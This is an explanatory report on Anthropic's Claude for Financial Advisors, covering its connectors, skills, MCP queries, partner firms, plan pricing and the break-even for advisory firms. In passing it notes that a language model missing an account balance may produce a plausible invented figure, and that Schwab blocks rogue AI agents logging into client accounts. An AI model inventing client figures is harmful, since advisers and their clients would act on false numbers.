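# Claude for Financial Advisors: Anthropic's tool for US financial advisers

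## Financial advisers, their software and the September 2026 launch

Claude for Financial Advisors is a software package that the artificial intelligence company Anthropic released on 14 September 2026. Anthropic built it for US financial advisers rather than for investors. It links Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to the programs where advisory firms keep their clients' accounts, plans and records. It also adds ready-made instructions for routine jobs such as preparing for a client meeting.

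### What an adviser does, and who pays

A financial adviser helps a person or a family decide how much to save, when to retire, what to invest in and how to pass on what is left. Most advisers treat a couple and all their accounts as a single client, called a household. A household might have a joint account, two retirement accounts and a trust for the children. Once or twice a year, the adviser meets with the household to review how the investments have done and whether the plan still holds. The review produces a list of tasks, such as moving some cash, changing a beneficiary or working out the tax on selling a holiday home.

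US law divides firms that give financial advice into two main kinds. A registered investment adviser (RIA) sells advice and registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, or with a state if it is small. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an RIA is a fiduciary, which means it must put the client's interest ahead of its own for as long as the relationship lasts. A broker-dealer sells securities or carries out trades in them. Since 2020, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest has required broker-dealers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. The duty applies to the recommendation, and a broker generally does not have to monitor the account afterwards.

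Clients usually pay an RIA around 1% of the assets it manages for them each year, or $20,000 on $2 million. The firm deducts this fee from the account in instalments. Some RIAs instead charge an hourly or flat fee. A broker traditionally earns a commission on each sale, which often comes out of the product's price or from its issuer, so the customer may never see a bill. Many advisers work under both sets of rules, and the new tool is not only for RIAs. Cohen (2026), in *Anthropic's Enterprise plan urged for advisors in Claude roll-out*, reported that users of one launch partner, the estate and tax planning company Wealth.com, could activate it across 2,500 RIAs and broker-dealers, including the large networks LPL, Cetera and Osaic.

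The percentage fee explains much of the interest in office software. A household pays the same whether its review takes three hours or twenty minutes to prepare, so an adviser can spend any time saved on another household.

### Where the client's information sits

RIAs seldom hold their clients' money. A custodian usually holds it and carries out the trades the adviser orders. Charles Schwab is the largest custodian. A custodian's records are the authoritative record of what a client owns, but they cover only the accounts at that custodian, so advisers also use portfolio reporting software such as Orion, Addepar, SS&C Black Diamond or Envestnet's Tamarac. These programs collect positions from one or more custodians, group the accounts into households, calculate returns and compare the holdings with the mix of investments the adviser and client agreed on.

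Advisers record personal news, such as the engagement of a client's daughter, in client relationship management (CRM) software like Wealthbox, along with telephone numbers, notes of past calls and the tasks the firm still has to do for the client. Planning software such as MoneyGuidePro holds the household's goals, income and spending, the assumptions about inflation and returns, and the resulting projection. Wealth.com's system covers estate documents, beneficiaries and tax returns. The newest addition in many offices is a meeting-note program, such as Zocks or Jump, which turns the conversation with a client into a written summary and a list of follow-ups.

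The average adviser uses roughly seven tools, according to an Anthropic estimate that Cohen quotes secondhand. The same client appears in most of them, but no single tool has the whole picture. InvestmentNews' *Anthropic debuts Claude For Advisors to augment, not supplant, existing advisor tech* (2026) describes an everyday example. To write the agenda for a review meeting, an adviser logs into Tamarac for investment performance, MoneyGuidePro for the latest projections and Zocks for the notes of the last annual review, then formats it all in Word. The industry calls this the "swivel chair" problem, which Anthropic's package addresses.

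### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are models of this kind.

A model on its own contains no record of a particular adviser's clients. Unless another system supplies an account's balance, the model can only respond that the figure is missing or, worse, produce a plausible one. InvestmentNews explains that companies selling AI software to advisers often leave calculations to ordinary "deterministic" code, which gives the same answer every time, because nobody can fully trust a probabilistic model with them. These companies, including Hazel, Slant and Jump, use OpenAI's or Anthropic's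 models instead of building their own, and add an interface, prepared prompts and links to the adviser's data. An adviser who used such a product before September 2026 may well have been using Claude without seeing its name.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, whereas a plain chatbot answers and stops. Given a goal, the agent sends a request to another program, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step, until the job is finished or it needs a person. For the review meeting, the adviser types an instruction to run the pre-meeting routine for a named household. Claude then queries the reporting software, the planning software and the meeting notes in turn and writes the agenda. Anthropic's guide for finance firms describes an agent that handles reconciliation over a month-end close lasting several hours. A wrong figure from the first query can carry through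 to everything the agent writes afterwards.

### From bankers' tools to advisers' tools

Anthropic's first product for the financial industry, announced in New York on 15 July 2025, had little to do with advisers. In Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services*, the typical output is an investment memo or a pitch deck. Banking Dive, a trade news site, also listed due diligence, market research, competitive benchmarking and financial modelling as uses. The outside data came from suppliers such as FactSet, PitchBook and S&P Global, which analysts at banks and funds use every day but a family's adviser may never use. In a testimonial for the launch, the investment firm Bridgewater compared Claude's precision to that of a junior analyst. This was a customer's praise on Anthropic's own page, but it shows that Anthropic had analysts' work in mind.

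Anthropic expanded its finance product on 27 October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Updates for Finance*. It released a test version of Claude in a Microsoft Excel sidebar and added connectors, which let Claude query other companies' systems, for live market data and portfolio analytics. It also added ready-made skills, which are folders of written instructions that Claude loads for one kind of task. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* gives the examples of building a discounted cash flow model, which values a company from its expected future cash, and writing a first research report on a stock.

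In the first half of 2026, Anthropic changed how it packaged its finance tools more than whom they were for. It published finance plugins, which are installable bundles of skills and connectors, for Claude Cowork, its product for multi-step office tasks. According to Anthropic's *Install financial services plugins for Cowork*, users add a public code repository, install a core financial analysis plugin with the shared tools and data connectors, and then choose other plugins to add. In May, Anthropic released a set of agent templates for finance work, which its *Agents for financial services* describes as reference designs that package skills and connectors for a given job. The same release introduced apps that put a data provider's own tools inside Claude, whereas connectors only fetch the provider's data.

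The models improved over the same months. According to Anthropic's product announcements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the testing company Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark in October 2025 with 55.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 led it in spring 2026 with 64.37%. The benchmark tests an analyst's work, so these scores don't measure how often Claude would get a retired couple's review right.

By the summer of 2026, the technical parts of the adviser package existed. Anthropic still needed skills for advisers' tasks and the agreement of the companies that hold advisers' data.

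### The launch at Future Proof

Anthropic released Claude for Financial Advisors on the first day of the Future Proof Festival, a wealth management conference in Huntington Beach, California. In *Anthropic’s 'big deal' Claude for Financial Advisors feels the love*, Rogers (2026) wrote that the release undoubtedly created the biggest buzz of the day. The package is a plugin, and InvestmentNews counted eight skills and 11 connectors in the first version. The skills include writing a pre-meeting brief, checking marketing material against SEC rules and measuring how far a portfolio has drifted from its target. *Anthropic rolls out Claude for US financial advisers* (2026), published in the British trade paper Professional Adviser, also lists follow-ups and CRM updates, and says the tool is for advisers in the US.

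One reason to begin in the United States may be that American adviser software was already fairly well integrated. Hugh Gallagher, who runs the Dublin firm Peak Financial and had crossed the Atlantic for the festival, told Rogers that US systems connect to one another through standard interfaces, while Irish ones remain more fragmented. This is only one visitor's account, but it matters in practice because a connector depends on software it can link to.

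Jonathan Pelosi, who heads Anthropic's financial services business and also fronted the July 2025 launch, was one of two executives who did most of the explaining. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic进军金融顾问市场！推出新款Claude工具 对接贝莱德等机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September 2026 launch, Pelosi argues that good financial guidance is scarce because advisers are a small and shrinking profession and many are retiring, so a tool that lets each adviser take on more clients does some good. He also said that Claude will not give anyone investment advice directly and that the judgement stays with the professional.

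Peter Nolan, Anthropic's head of asset and wealth management, was asked on a festival panel what happens to client data. "We don't train on data, it's as simple as that," he said, in Rogers' account. InvestmentNews, however, ties that protection to business-level subscriptions, which it calls a virtual requirement for any firm with client data to protect. An adviser who signs up privately for a consumer plan therefore can't assume Nolan's statement applies.

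Anthropic may also have a separate product for the public. Five days after the launch, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic’s Next Claude Feature Could Reach Into Your Bank Account*, reported signs that the company was testing Claude Money, a feature that could connect a person's bank accounts to Claude for spending analysis and financial planning. If it ships, some clients will have already asked Claude about their finances before their review with an adviser.

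OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for the financial industry a few days before Anthropic's launch. According to *Anthropic mira consultores financeiros com nova ferramenta do Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Folha de S.Paulo, OpenAI's version gives investment bankers and equity analysts tools for research, modelling and client materials. It is closer to what Anthropic had been selling to banks since July 2025 than to Claude for Financial Advisors, which competed more directly with the specialist software advisers already used.

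### The partners

How useful the package is to a firm depends largely on whether the firm's software is on the list. The table shows the companies named in press accounts of the two rounds of announcements, sorted by main line of business.

| Line of business | Launch, 14 September 2026 | Announced 27 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custody | Charles Schwab | |
| Portfolio reporting | Addepar, Envestnet (Tamarac), Orion, SS&C Black Diamond | |
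| CRM | Wealthbox | |
| Financial, estate and tax planning | MoneyGuidePro, Wealth.com | Conquest |
| Meeting notes | Zocks | Jump (expansion of an existing link) |
| Asset management | BlackRock, Vanguard | Invesco |
| Access to private and other alternative investments | iCapital | CAIS |
| Moving portfolios with less tax | | 55ip |
| Finding new clients | | FINNY |
| Services to independent RIAs | Dynasty Financial Partners | |

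Schwab appears in the table, but the link to its custody data was still not live eight weeks after the launch, according to InvestmentNews. *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?* (Salinger, 2026) notes that Schwab was the only custodian among the launch partners, and its name did much to make the launch look significant. Neither round of announcements included a planned direct link for firms that keep their accounts at another custodian, such as Fidelity.

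凤凰网 noted that the tool could bring BlackRock and Vanguard more business by introducing more advisers to their research and portfolio analysis. Advisers increasingly use model portfolios, which are ready-made mixes of funds that an asset manager designs and an adviser applies to many clients. BlackRock alone manages about $300 billion in them. Jaime Magyera, who leads BlackRock's US wealth advisory and retirement business, described advisers' growing wish to hand off part of their work as one of the biggest trends the company sees. Advisers who use a fund company's analysis in Claude are relying on a company that also sells funds.

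The second round came on the opening day of Schwab's annual IMPACT conference in Boston, a day after Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. *Anthropic extends reach into advisory industry with slew of new partners* (Rogers, 2026) lists five companies with new connectors: Invesco, CAIS, Conquest, FINNY and 55ip, a subsidiary of J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Michael Camp of 55ip said the company would supply the package's first skill for tax transition, which means moving a new client's existing holdings into a new portfolio without triggering a large capital gains tax bill. Jump, which already had a one-click connector to Claude, added skills that use its meeting records to turn advisers' and clients' discussions and decisions into next steps.

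Cohen (2026) reported on 28 October, in *Schwab offers $4,800 credit to cover Claude enterprise seat cost for RIAs*, that the custodian Schwab would give $4,800 in credits to RIAs that signed up for Claude's Enterprise plan, the subscription with the strongest security controls. The plan requires at least 20 seats, more than most firms that use Schwab can fill.

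## How the tool connects Claude to an adviser's systems

The Claude for Financial Advisors plugin combines connectors, which give Claude access to a firm's software, with skills, which give it instructions for the firm's routine jobs.

Client records stay in Tamarac, Wealthbox and the firm's other programs rather than in the plugin, and Claude fetches what it needs for each job. Nolan calls Claude an "orchestrator" over a firm's existing systems. Claude chooses which systems to query and in what order, then combines the replies. The reporting software still calculates the returns, and the planning software still runs the projections. InvestmentNews likewise describes the aim as moving data in and out of the tools advisers already have, at least for now, rather than replacing them. Because Claude relies on the firm's records, a brief will miss anything nobody wrote down, such as a client's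 daughter's upcoming wedding.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an adviser types "prepare me for the Lee review". The Lees are an invented household, but the steps follow the general design of Claude's skills and connectors.

Claude starts with a short description of every installed skill and every tool its connectors offer. The request matches the description of the skill for preparing for a meeting, so Claude loads that skill's full instructions. The adviser could also call the skill directly with a command, which InvestmentNews gives as "run /pre-meeting". Anthropic's guide to its earlier finance plugins likewise describes letting Claude match a skill automatically or typing a slash command.

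The instructions list what a brief should contain, and Claude looks for connectors that can supply that information. First it has to identify the household. The firm may have three clients named Lee, and Tamarac and Wealthbox may use different ID numbers for the same client. If more than one household fits, Claude should stop and ask, because a wrong guess would put one family's finances into another family's brief.

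Claude then queries the connected service with the permissions of the person using it, according to Anthropic's help pages. An employee who can't open the Lees' trust account in Tamarac can't reach it through Claude either. The exception is a custom connector that uses a shared credential, meaning one login for the whole office. A junior employee could then use Claude to see any records the shared login can open, including ones the employee's own login would hide.

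The replies come back as text, and Claude may send more queries after reading them. If Tamarac shows that the Lees withdrew $80,000 in June, Claude can search the meeting notes for the reason. When Claude has enough material, it writes the brief.

Writing the brief changes nothing in the firm's other systems. To email the agenda to the Lees or add a task to the CRM, Claude has to use a tool that acts on another system. Normally, the application shows the proposed action and waits for the adviser to approve it, but this depends on the settings. *Talk to Your Portfolio* (Praissman, 2026) describes these settings for a separate Claude connector that the broker Interactive Brokers offers its customers. The user can permit, prohibit or always allow access to balances, orders, positions and account summaries. Someone who picks "always allow" for a tool won't see the approval request for it again,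 so a firm that relies on the approval step needs to check what its staff have chosen.

### What a query and its reply contain

The connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* defines as an open protocol linking AI applications with tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024. Connecting three AI products to eleven adviser systems would take 33 separate links without a shared protocol, but only 14 implementations with one, because each product and each system needs to support the protocol only once. A software company can also offer the same link to Anthropic's competitors. Schwab is running a separate MCP pilot for traders that began with a single AI model, and EconoTimes reported in October that Schwab plans to add more.

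To offer a connector, a company runs an MCP server, a program that provides access to its data and publishes a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, what it does and what inputs it needs. For example, Playbooks' *schwab mcp server* documents an unofficial server for Schwab accounts that is not part of Anthropic's package. The server's getAccounts tool returns accounts with their positions and balances, and its getOrders tool returns orders and can filter them by status, time range and symbol.

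When Claude needs data, it writes the name of a tool and its inputs. The Claude application sends these to the server along with proof that the adviser has logged in, so the model doesn't need a password. The example below is a query for the Lees' positions, with an invented tool name, household number and figures.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_positions",
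    "arguments": {
      "household_id": "LEE-0142",
      "as_of": "2026-11-30"
    }
  }
}
```

The server might reply as follows.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "As of 2026-11-30. Joint taxable account: US share index fund, value $312,000, cost basis $188,400."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

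The first line names the message format. The number 7 matches the reply to its query, which matters when Claude has several queries running at once. The "method" field marks the message as a request to use a tool, and "params" gives the tool's name and inputs. In the reply, "content" holds the data and "isError" shows whether the tool failed.

The server's reply doesn't include the Lees' untaxed gain on the fund, which is $123,600. To get that figure, Claude has to subtract the cost basis (what the Lees paid for the fund, for tax purposes) from the fund's current value, or run code that does. The reply also has no target for how much the Lees should hold in shares, which Claude would have to get from another tool.

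Reporting systems usually update overnight, while a custodian may supply figures from the same day. Two replies can therefore give different figures for the same account without either being wrong, so a good brief includes the date of each figure.

### The eleven launch connectors

*Anthropic lanza Claude para asesores financieros* (Blanco, 2026) lists the eleven companies with new connectors at launch and gives Anthropic's description of what they supply. The entries below for Addepar, BlackRock, Schwab and Envestnet follow that description. The entries for the other seven describe the kind of information each company's product holds, and a connector may give Claude access to only part of it.

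| Connector | Type of system | Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addepar | Portfolio reporting | Portfolio data and analytics across public and private markets |
| BlackRock | Asset management | Model portfolios, portfolio construction and analytics, through its Advisor Center |
| Charles Schwab | Custody | Balances, positions, transactions, cost basis, alerts and the status of money movements |
| Envestnet | Portfolio reporting and planning | Accounts and households from Tamarac, and a snapshot of the financial plan from MoneyGuide |
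| iCapital | Alternative investments | Information on private funds and other alternative investments |
| Orion | Portfolio reporting | Accounts, holdings and performance |
| SS&C Black Diamond | Portfolio reporting | Accounts, holdings and performance |
| Vanguard | Asset management | Investment research and portfolio analysis |
| Wealthbox | CRM | Contacts, notes and tasks |
| Wealth.com | Estate and tax planning | Estate documents, beneficiaries and tax returns |
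| Zocks | Meeting notes | Summaries of conversations, client facts and follow-ups |

InvestmentNews also counts eleven, but it lists Envestnet's two products separately and leaves out Schwab.

Most of these systems hold records about the firm's clients. BlackRock and Vanguard mainly supply their own models and research, so an adviser may have to send them client data to use it. To get BlackRock's analytics on the Lees' portfolio, for example, the adviser has to include the Lees' holdings in the query. A firm deciding which connectors to turn on should therefore consider what data its queries send out as well as what comes back.

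Few firms would use all eleven, since Orion, Addepar, Black Diamond and Tamarac do much the same job. Blanco argues that the package's value depends on how much the list overlaps with the systems a firm already uses, and that much of the benefit is lost if the firm's custodian or CRM is missing. Claude also already had connectors that aren't in the table, for Microsoft 365, Salesforce, DocuSign, Box, FactSet, S&P Global and Morningstar. A firm that keeps its client records in Salesforce, for example, doesn't need Wealthbox.

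Accounts differ on whether the Schwab connector works yet. The Professions Cloud's *Schwab Brings Claude and Ester to RIAs* (2026) reported on 31 October that Schwab had added Claude for Financial Advisors and Ester, Wealth.com's tax and estate planning agent, to Advisor Center, its website for advisers. Nine days later, InvestmentNews wrote that the Claude connection was not live. Schwab's *What's New* (2026), a list of additions to Advisor Center that runs to November, announces Ester but doesn't mention Claude. The omission fits InvestmentNews' account better, but it is weak evidence because the page covers only "other enhancements".

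In the meantime, a firm can get much of the same information to Claude through other software. Reporting software such as Orion already collects positions from Schwab, and Claude can query it. Zocks also has its own link to Schwab. According to its entry in Schwab's product directory, advisers can pull live balances, positions, transactions and cost basis into Zocks for meeting preparation and client emails. A firm would need to ask Zocks whether its connector passes any of this data to Claude. Without the direct link, a firm mainly loses up-to-date information on things like alerts and transfers in progress.

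### Reading and writing

A read-only connector can retrieve data, while one that writes can also change data in the other system, such as by adding a task or editing a phone number. Writing is riskier because a mistake in the CRM may mislead everyone who opens the client's record, whereas a mistake in a brief has no effect until someone acts on it.

Alison Dooher, head of AI for Schwab Advisor Services, told Cohen that the company is "starting with read-only", which leaves open whether it will allow more later. Claude can view and analyse account information, including the status of a transfer, but can't place a trade, move money or start a transfer. Schwab also masks account numbers and doesn't pass on Social Security numbers. The masking protects clients, but it might make it harder for Claude to match accounts in Schwab's data with those in Orion if a couple has two similar retirement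 accounts.

At least one connector must be able to write data, because Professional Adviser lists CRM updates among the launch features. Wealthbox is the only CRM among the eleven, so its connector very probably can, although the updates could instead go through the existing Salesforce connector. InvestmentNews describes the connectors as data feeds "to and from" advisers' tools but doesn't specify which ones can write. There is little reason for the BlackRock or Vanguard connectors to change a client's record.

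Before turning on a connector, a firm can check the list of tools in its settings to see whether it can write data or only read it. Tools with names like "get_positions" read data. If the list includes a tool that writes data, with a name like "create_task" or "update_contact", the firm can block it or require approval for each use.

Schwab enforces its read-only rule on its own servers, so no setting in Claude can override it. An approval setting inside Claude, however, protects the firm only as long as nobody changes it. Even when a connector is read-only, Claude can copy the data it reads elsewhere if another connector allows it. For example, it could put the Lees' Schwab balances in a CRM note or an email. A firm should therefore review all of an employee's connectors together, since one that seems harmless alone may not be harmless when combined with one that sends email.

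### The launch skills

Press accounts describe most of the eight launch skills by the job they do rather than by name. The table lists those jobs and the material each one needs.

| Job | Takes in | Produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-meeting brief | Investment performance, planning projections, notes of earlier meetings | A brief and an agenda |
| Portfolio drift review | Current holdings and the target mix | The gaps between the two |
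| Marketing check | A draft advertisement, web page or post | Possible breaches of the SEC's Marketing Rule |
| Estate and tax briefing | Estate documents and tax information | A summary for the adviser |
| Meeting follow-up | Notes of the conversation | Messages and next steps |
| CRM update | Facts and tasks from a meeting | New entries in the client's record |

The last two may be parts of one skill. iProUP's *Anthropic lanza Claude para asesores financieros* (2026), an Argentine report on the launch, describes the features more broadly, as help with meetings, portfolios, compliance and client communications.

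The jobs differ in how much judgement they leave to Claude. Measuring drift is mostly arithmetic. If the Lees have $2 million and a target of 60% in shares, and a rising market has taken them to 67%, they hold $140,000 more in shares than planned. With the right holdings and target, there is one correct answer. The marketing check involves reading an advertisement against the Marketing Rule, which governs how RIAs advertise and generally requires an advertisement that shows returns before fees to show them after fees as well. A missing figure is easy to spot, but two compliance officers might disagree about whether a sentence misleads the reader.

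In October, 55ip announced a tax transition skill, adding to the original eight skills. The new skill works with a connector to the company's ActiveTax technology, Rogers reported. This arrangement is sensible because Claude can handle the request and explain the result, while 55ip's software presumably does the tax calculations.

### Inside a skill file

Anthropic publishes the package's skills in a public code repository, as it did with its earlier finance plugins. One of the earlier skills, *client-review*, does a very similar job and shows how these skill files work.

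The plain-text file opens with the skill's name and a description of what the skill produces for review meetings: a performance summary, an allocation analysis, talking points and action items. Claude uses this description to decide whether the skill fits a request, so it may not use a good skill if the description is vague.

In the first numbered step, Claude gathers the client's context: household members, account types, total assets, life stage, the date of the last meeting and anything still outstanding from it. It also looks up the investment policy statement, which records the client's target mix, risk tolerance and any restrictions. In the second step, Claude fills in a table of returns for each account and for the whole household, with columns for the quarter to date, the year to date, one year, three years and the period since the account began.

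A firm can copy such a file and change it without a programmer. For example, it can add "5-Year" to the table's headings if its reviews always include five-year returns, or add a sentence requiring all returns to be shown after fees. Aaron Steinberg, an industry consultant whom Cohen quotes, expects this work to take real effort, including "deciding what the compliance skill should actually be checking for." That seems right to the extent that firms differ, since one that never publishes client testimonials needs a shorter check than one that puts them on its home page.

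Claude reads the edited file as text and usually follows its instructions, but it may skip a step or misinterpret one. When a calculation must come out the same way every time, a skill can include a script that Claude runs instead of working out the answer itself. A firm that edits its copy also has to decide what to do when Anthropic publishes a new version, which won't include the firm's changes.

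Anthropic also offers larger firms the skills in the earlier collection as a Cowork plugin or through a programming interface, so that a firm can run them inside its own software.

### Chat, Cowork and the choice of model

When the package came out, Claude's chat and Claude Cowork were separate products, and Cowork was meant for longer jobs. Blanco lists Cowork as a requirement for the adviser plugin. According to Anthropic's guide to the earlier finance plugins, users had to open the Claude desktop app, select the Cowork tab and add the plugin there.

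On 16 September, two days after the launch, Anthropic announced that it was merging the two products. The main change for advisers is that they no longer have to decide which one to use for a job. An adviser can ask a quick question about the Lees and then request the full brief in the same place. By November, InvestmentNews described the plugin as running directly from the Claude chat box. Firms that wrote training notes in the first days may want to check them, since instructions to "select the Cowork tab" may no longer match the screen.

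The plugin's skills and connectors work with whichever Claude model the user or the firm has selected. The same request can produce a different brief after the model changes, even if the skill file and the client's data are identical. A firm that tests a skill before giving it to staff should record which model it used and repeat the test when the model changes.

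## Choosing a plan, counting the cost and opening access to client data

Before comparing prices, a firm should check its custodian and CRM against the list of connectors, because a poor match settles the matter cheaply.

### Checking the fit

Schwab was the only custodian at launch, and none of the companies Rogers listed in October is a custodian. *TaxStatus, Nitrogen plug into Claude and ChatGPT in advisor AI push* (Almazora, 2026) reports that two more software companies followed in November, with connectors that bring Internal Revenue Service tax data and planning workflows into both AI products. Neither company holds client assets, so firms that keep their accounts with other custodians still had no direct link.

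Many of them can tolerate the gap because their portfolio reporting software can supply much of the same data. A missing CRM connector is harder to work around. Claude has connectors for Wealthbox and Salesforce, but a firm that uses Redtail, which belongs to Orion, would have to ask whether Orion's connector covers it. If it doesn't, staff will have to paste Claude's notes into the CRM by hand.

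A firm can quickly test the connectors' coverage by marking which program each figure in its last review agenda came from. If the connectors cover only half of those programs, the adviser will still be switching between windows.

Anthropic's *Release notes* for 20 November announce a test version of computer use for organisations, which lets Claude see a user's screen and work in the desktop programs the user allows. In principle, Claude could then read a custodian's website without a connector. A firm should get the custodian's permission first. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Schwab is already blocking AI agents that try to log in on clients' behalf. The report concerns consumer products such as Meta's Muse rather than advisers' own logins, but a custodian's security system may not distinguish between them.

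### What the plans cost

The firm pays for the Claude plan it uses to run the plugin, and none of the price reports mentions a separate fee for the plugin. Anthropic measures usage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes.

On the Enterprise plan, the seat fee covers only access. Anthropic bills every token separately at API rates, the prices it charges software developers, according to its article *What is the Enterprise plan?* In September, Cohen reported a fee of $20 per user per month and a minimum of 20 seats. A November price guide by Runbear (2026), a company that sells shared AI agents, gives the same terms. The minimum is 20 seats for firms that buy online and 50 for those that buy through Anthropic's sales team. Anthropic charges for the year's seats at the start, according to *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, so even a tiny firm that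 buys online pays $4,800 for seats before its first query. Online buyers also pay for their usage in advance.

The Team plan suits smaller groups. According to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*, it covers 2 to 150 people, and a standard seat costs $20 a month on an annual contract or $25 month to month. A premium seat costs $100 or $125 on the same terms and allows five times as much usage per session. Both seats include usage up to a weekly limit. A person who reaches the limit can wait for it to reset, or the firm can buy credits to continue. Anthropic doesn't say how many meeting briefs these limits allow, so a firm can only find out by trying.

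Anthropic estimates that Claude will cost advisers $70 to $120 per user per month, a figure Blanco attributes to Nolan. In late October, Geoff Moore, chief information officer of Valmark Financial Group, gave Anthropic's guidance as $75 to $120. Cohen reported that Moore found this range reasonable from watching Valmark's advisers, but that he said some were paying more than $300. According to Runbear, Anthropic's stock market filing puts average spending by Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, below $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026. That average presumably includes many people who rarely open Claude, so an adviser who prepares every review with it will probably cost more.

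It isn't clear whether the estimate includes the $20 seat, so the table gives a range for Enterprise. The low figure assumes $70 with the seat included, which leaves $50 for usage, and the high figure assumes $120 of usage on top of the seats. All figures are for one year at list prices on annual contracts, before tax.

| People using Claude | Team, standard seats | Team, premium seats | Enterprise, seats only | Enterprise with usage |
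| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $1,200 | $6,000 | $4,800 | $7,800 to $12,000 |
| 10 | $2,400 | $12,000 | $4,800 | $10,800 to $19,200 |
| 20 | $4,800 | $24,000 | $4,800 | $16,800 to $33,600 |

Steinberg calculated that a firm with ten advisers would pay $8,400 to $14,400 a year. The multiplication is right, but it omits the ten unused seats the firm would also have to buy on the Enterprise plan, which cost another $2,400 a year. For a firm of five, the minimum on that plan is $80 per person per month before usage, four times the advertised price.

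### What uses up tokens

InvestmentNews' *What is a token* estimates that running a comprehensive financial plan through a top model takes about 250,000 tokens and costs $3.75 to $7.50. The estimate uses mid-2026 prices, and Claude has become cheaper since. Runbear lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. If the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000, the plan costs $1.80. The same job costs 90 cents on the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and $3.60 on the more powerful Fable 5.2.

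An agent uses more tokens than its conversation contains, because the application resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose a brief for the Lees starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and takes ten steps, and each reply from a connector adds 5,000. At the last step the conversation is 65,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 425,000 tokens of input in total, which would cost $1.70 at the full Opus price. Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens for text it has recently processed and stored, so if all the repeated text qualifies, the input costs less than 50 cents.

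Meeting briefs alone are therefore unlikely to produce a $300 bill. Long documents, expensive models and agents that run for hours are more likely causes. InvestmentNews' guide compares the cost of running an agent for an hour to a senior associate's billable time. That may be true of some jobs, but Moore's figures suggest that few advisers run many such jobs.

Both organisational plans let an administrator cap spending for the firm, and in some cases for each person. In October, Anthropic added group spending limits to Enterprise, along with a choice of models by role and an "Efficient mode" that restricts users to the cheaper models. In November, it began testing tags that let eligible Enterprise customers track spending by client number, so a firm could see what each household's work costs.

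Specialist adviser software usually charges a flat fee instead. InvestmentNews points out that light users of such software in effect subsidise heavy ones, and that firms like the predictable bill. Claude's Enterprise plan costs more in a busy month. Claude also needs most of the firm's existing programs to work, so the firm pays for Claude on top of them unless it finds one it can cancel.

### How many hours must it save?

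The break-even depends on what an hour of staff time is worth and how long set-up takes. There are no good published figures for set-up time, so suppose it takes 60 hours across the firm, including training, and that an hour is worth $100. Set-up then costs $6,000.

A firm of ten on the Enterprise plan, at the high end of the table, spends $25,200 in the first year. It breaks even if each person saves 25 hours that year, or about two hours a month. In a firm of five on the same plan, each person needs to save three hours a month. With standard Team seats, each person in the firm of five needs to save a little over one hour a month in the first year, nearly all of it to cover the cost of set-up, and 12 minutes a month from the second year.

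These are hours saved after subtracting the time spent checking Claude's output, and the firm has to be able to use them. An adviser who finishes at four instead of five gains an hour, but the firm's income is the same. If the saved time lets the firm take on one more household with $2 million, the fee of about $20,000 would cover the table's highest annual bill for ten people, before set-up and the cost of serving the new client.

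### The small-firm objection

Tyrone Ross runs 401 Financial, a small RIA, and Turnqey Labs, a cryptocurrency software company. He told Cohen that the RIA has individual Claude plans, while Turnqey has an Enterprise plan that lets its staff get into research much faster. Ross said of smaller advisers without Enterprise, "I'm not sure how well this is going to work." Steinberg had doubts about the cost and about the work of configuring nine or more connectors and adapting the skills.

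Dooher told Cohen that Schwab's $4,800 credit was meant to make the cost of the 20 seats "kind of net neutral" for smaller firms. About 11,000 of the nearly 17,000 RIAs that use Schwab manage less than $100 million, and these typically have fewer than 20 advisers. The credit covers exactly one year of seats but no usage, and the firm pays for the seats itself from the second year. The offer was only for new Enterprise customers and ran to 30 November, so a firm that signs up in December would need to ask whether Schwab still honours it.

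The Team plan weakens the objection about price. A standard Team seat costs the same $20 and includes usage, although Cohen wrote in September that small firms would probably have to choose plans with higher costs per user. A five-person firm could give its heaviest user a premium seat and the others standard ones for $2,160 a year. Even the full Enterprise bill of $12,000 would be 2.4% of revenue for a firm that earns 1% on $50 million.

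Steinberg's point about effort is more convincing. Set-up takes about sixty hours whether a firm has five people or fifty, and a small firm has no technology department to do it. It may make sense for a small firm to start with two or three connectors and one skill.

Whether Team is enough depends on the controls the firm needs. Schwab asks advisers to use one of Anthropic's commercial plans and mostly recommends Enterprise for its compliance and security features. Blanco says the adviser plugin is available on Enterprise plans with audit logs, so a small firm should confirm that the plugin installs on Team before paying for a year. Runbear argues that companies often buy Enterprise before confirming that they need it. None of these sources is neutral, since Anthropic and its partners want Enterprise customers and Runbear sells an alternative to buying more seats. It is sensible to choose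 based on whether the firm needs an audit log, since only Enterprise has one.

### Training and retention

Nolan's statement that Anthropic doesn't train on data is broadly right for organisations but wrong as a general rule. Anthropic says in *Claude enterprise solutions* that it doesn't train its models on customers' inputs and outputs "by default". A customer could still agree to share data, so an administrator should make sure that nobody at the firm has.

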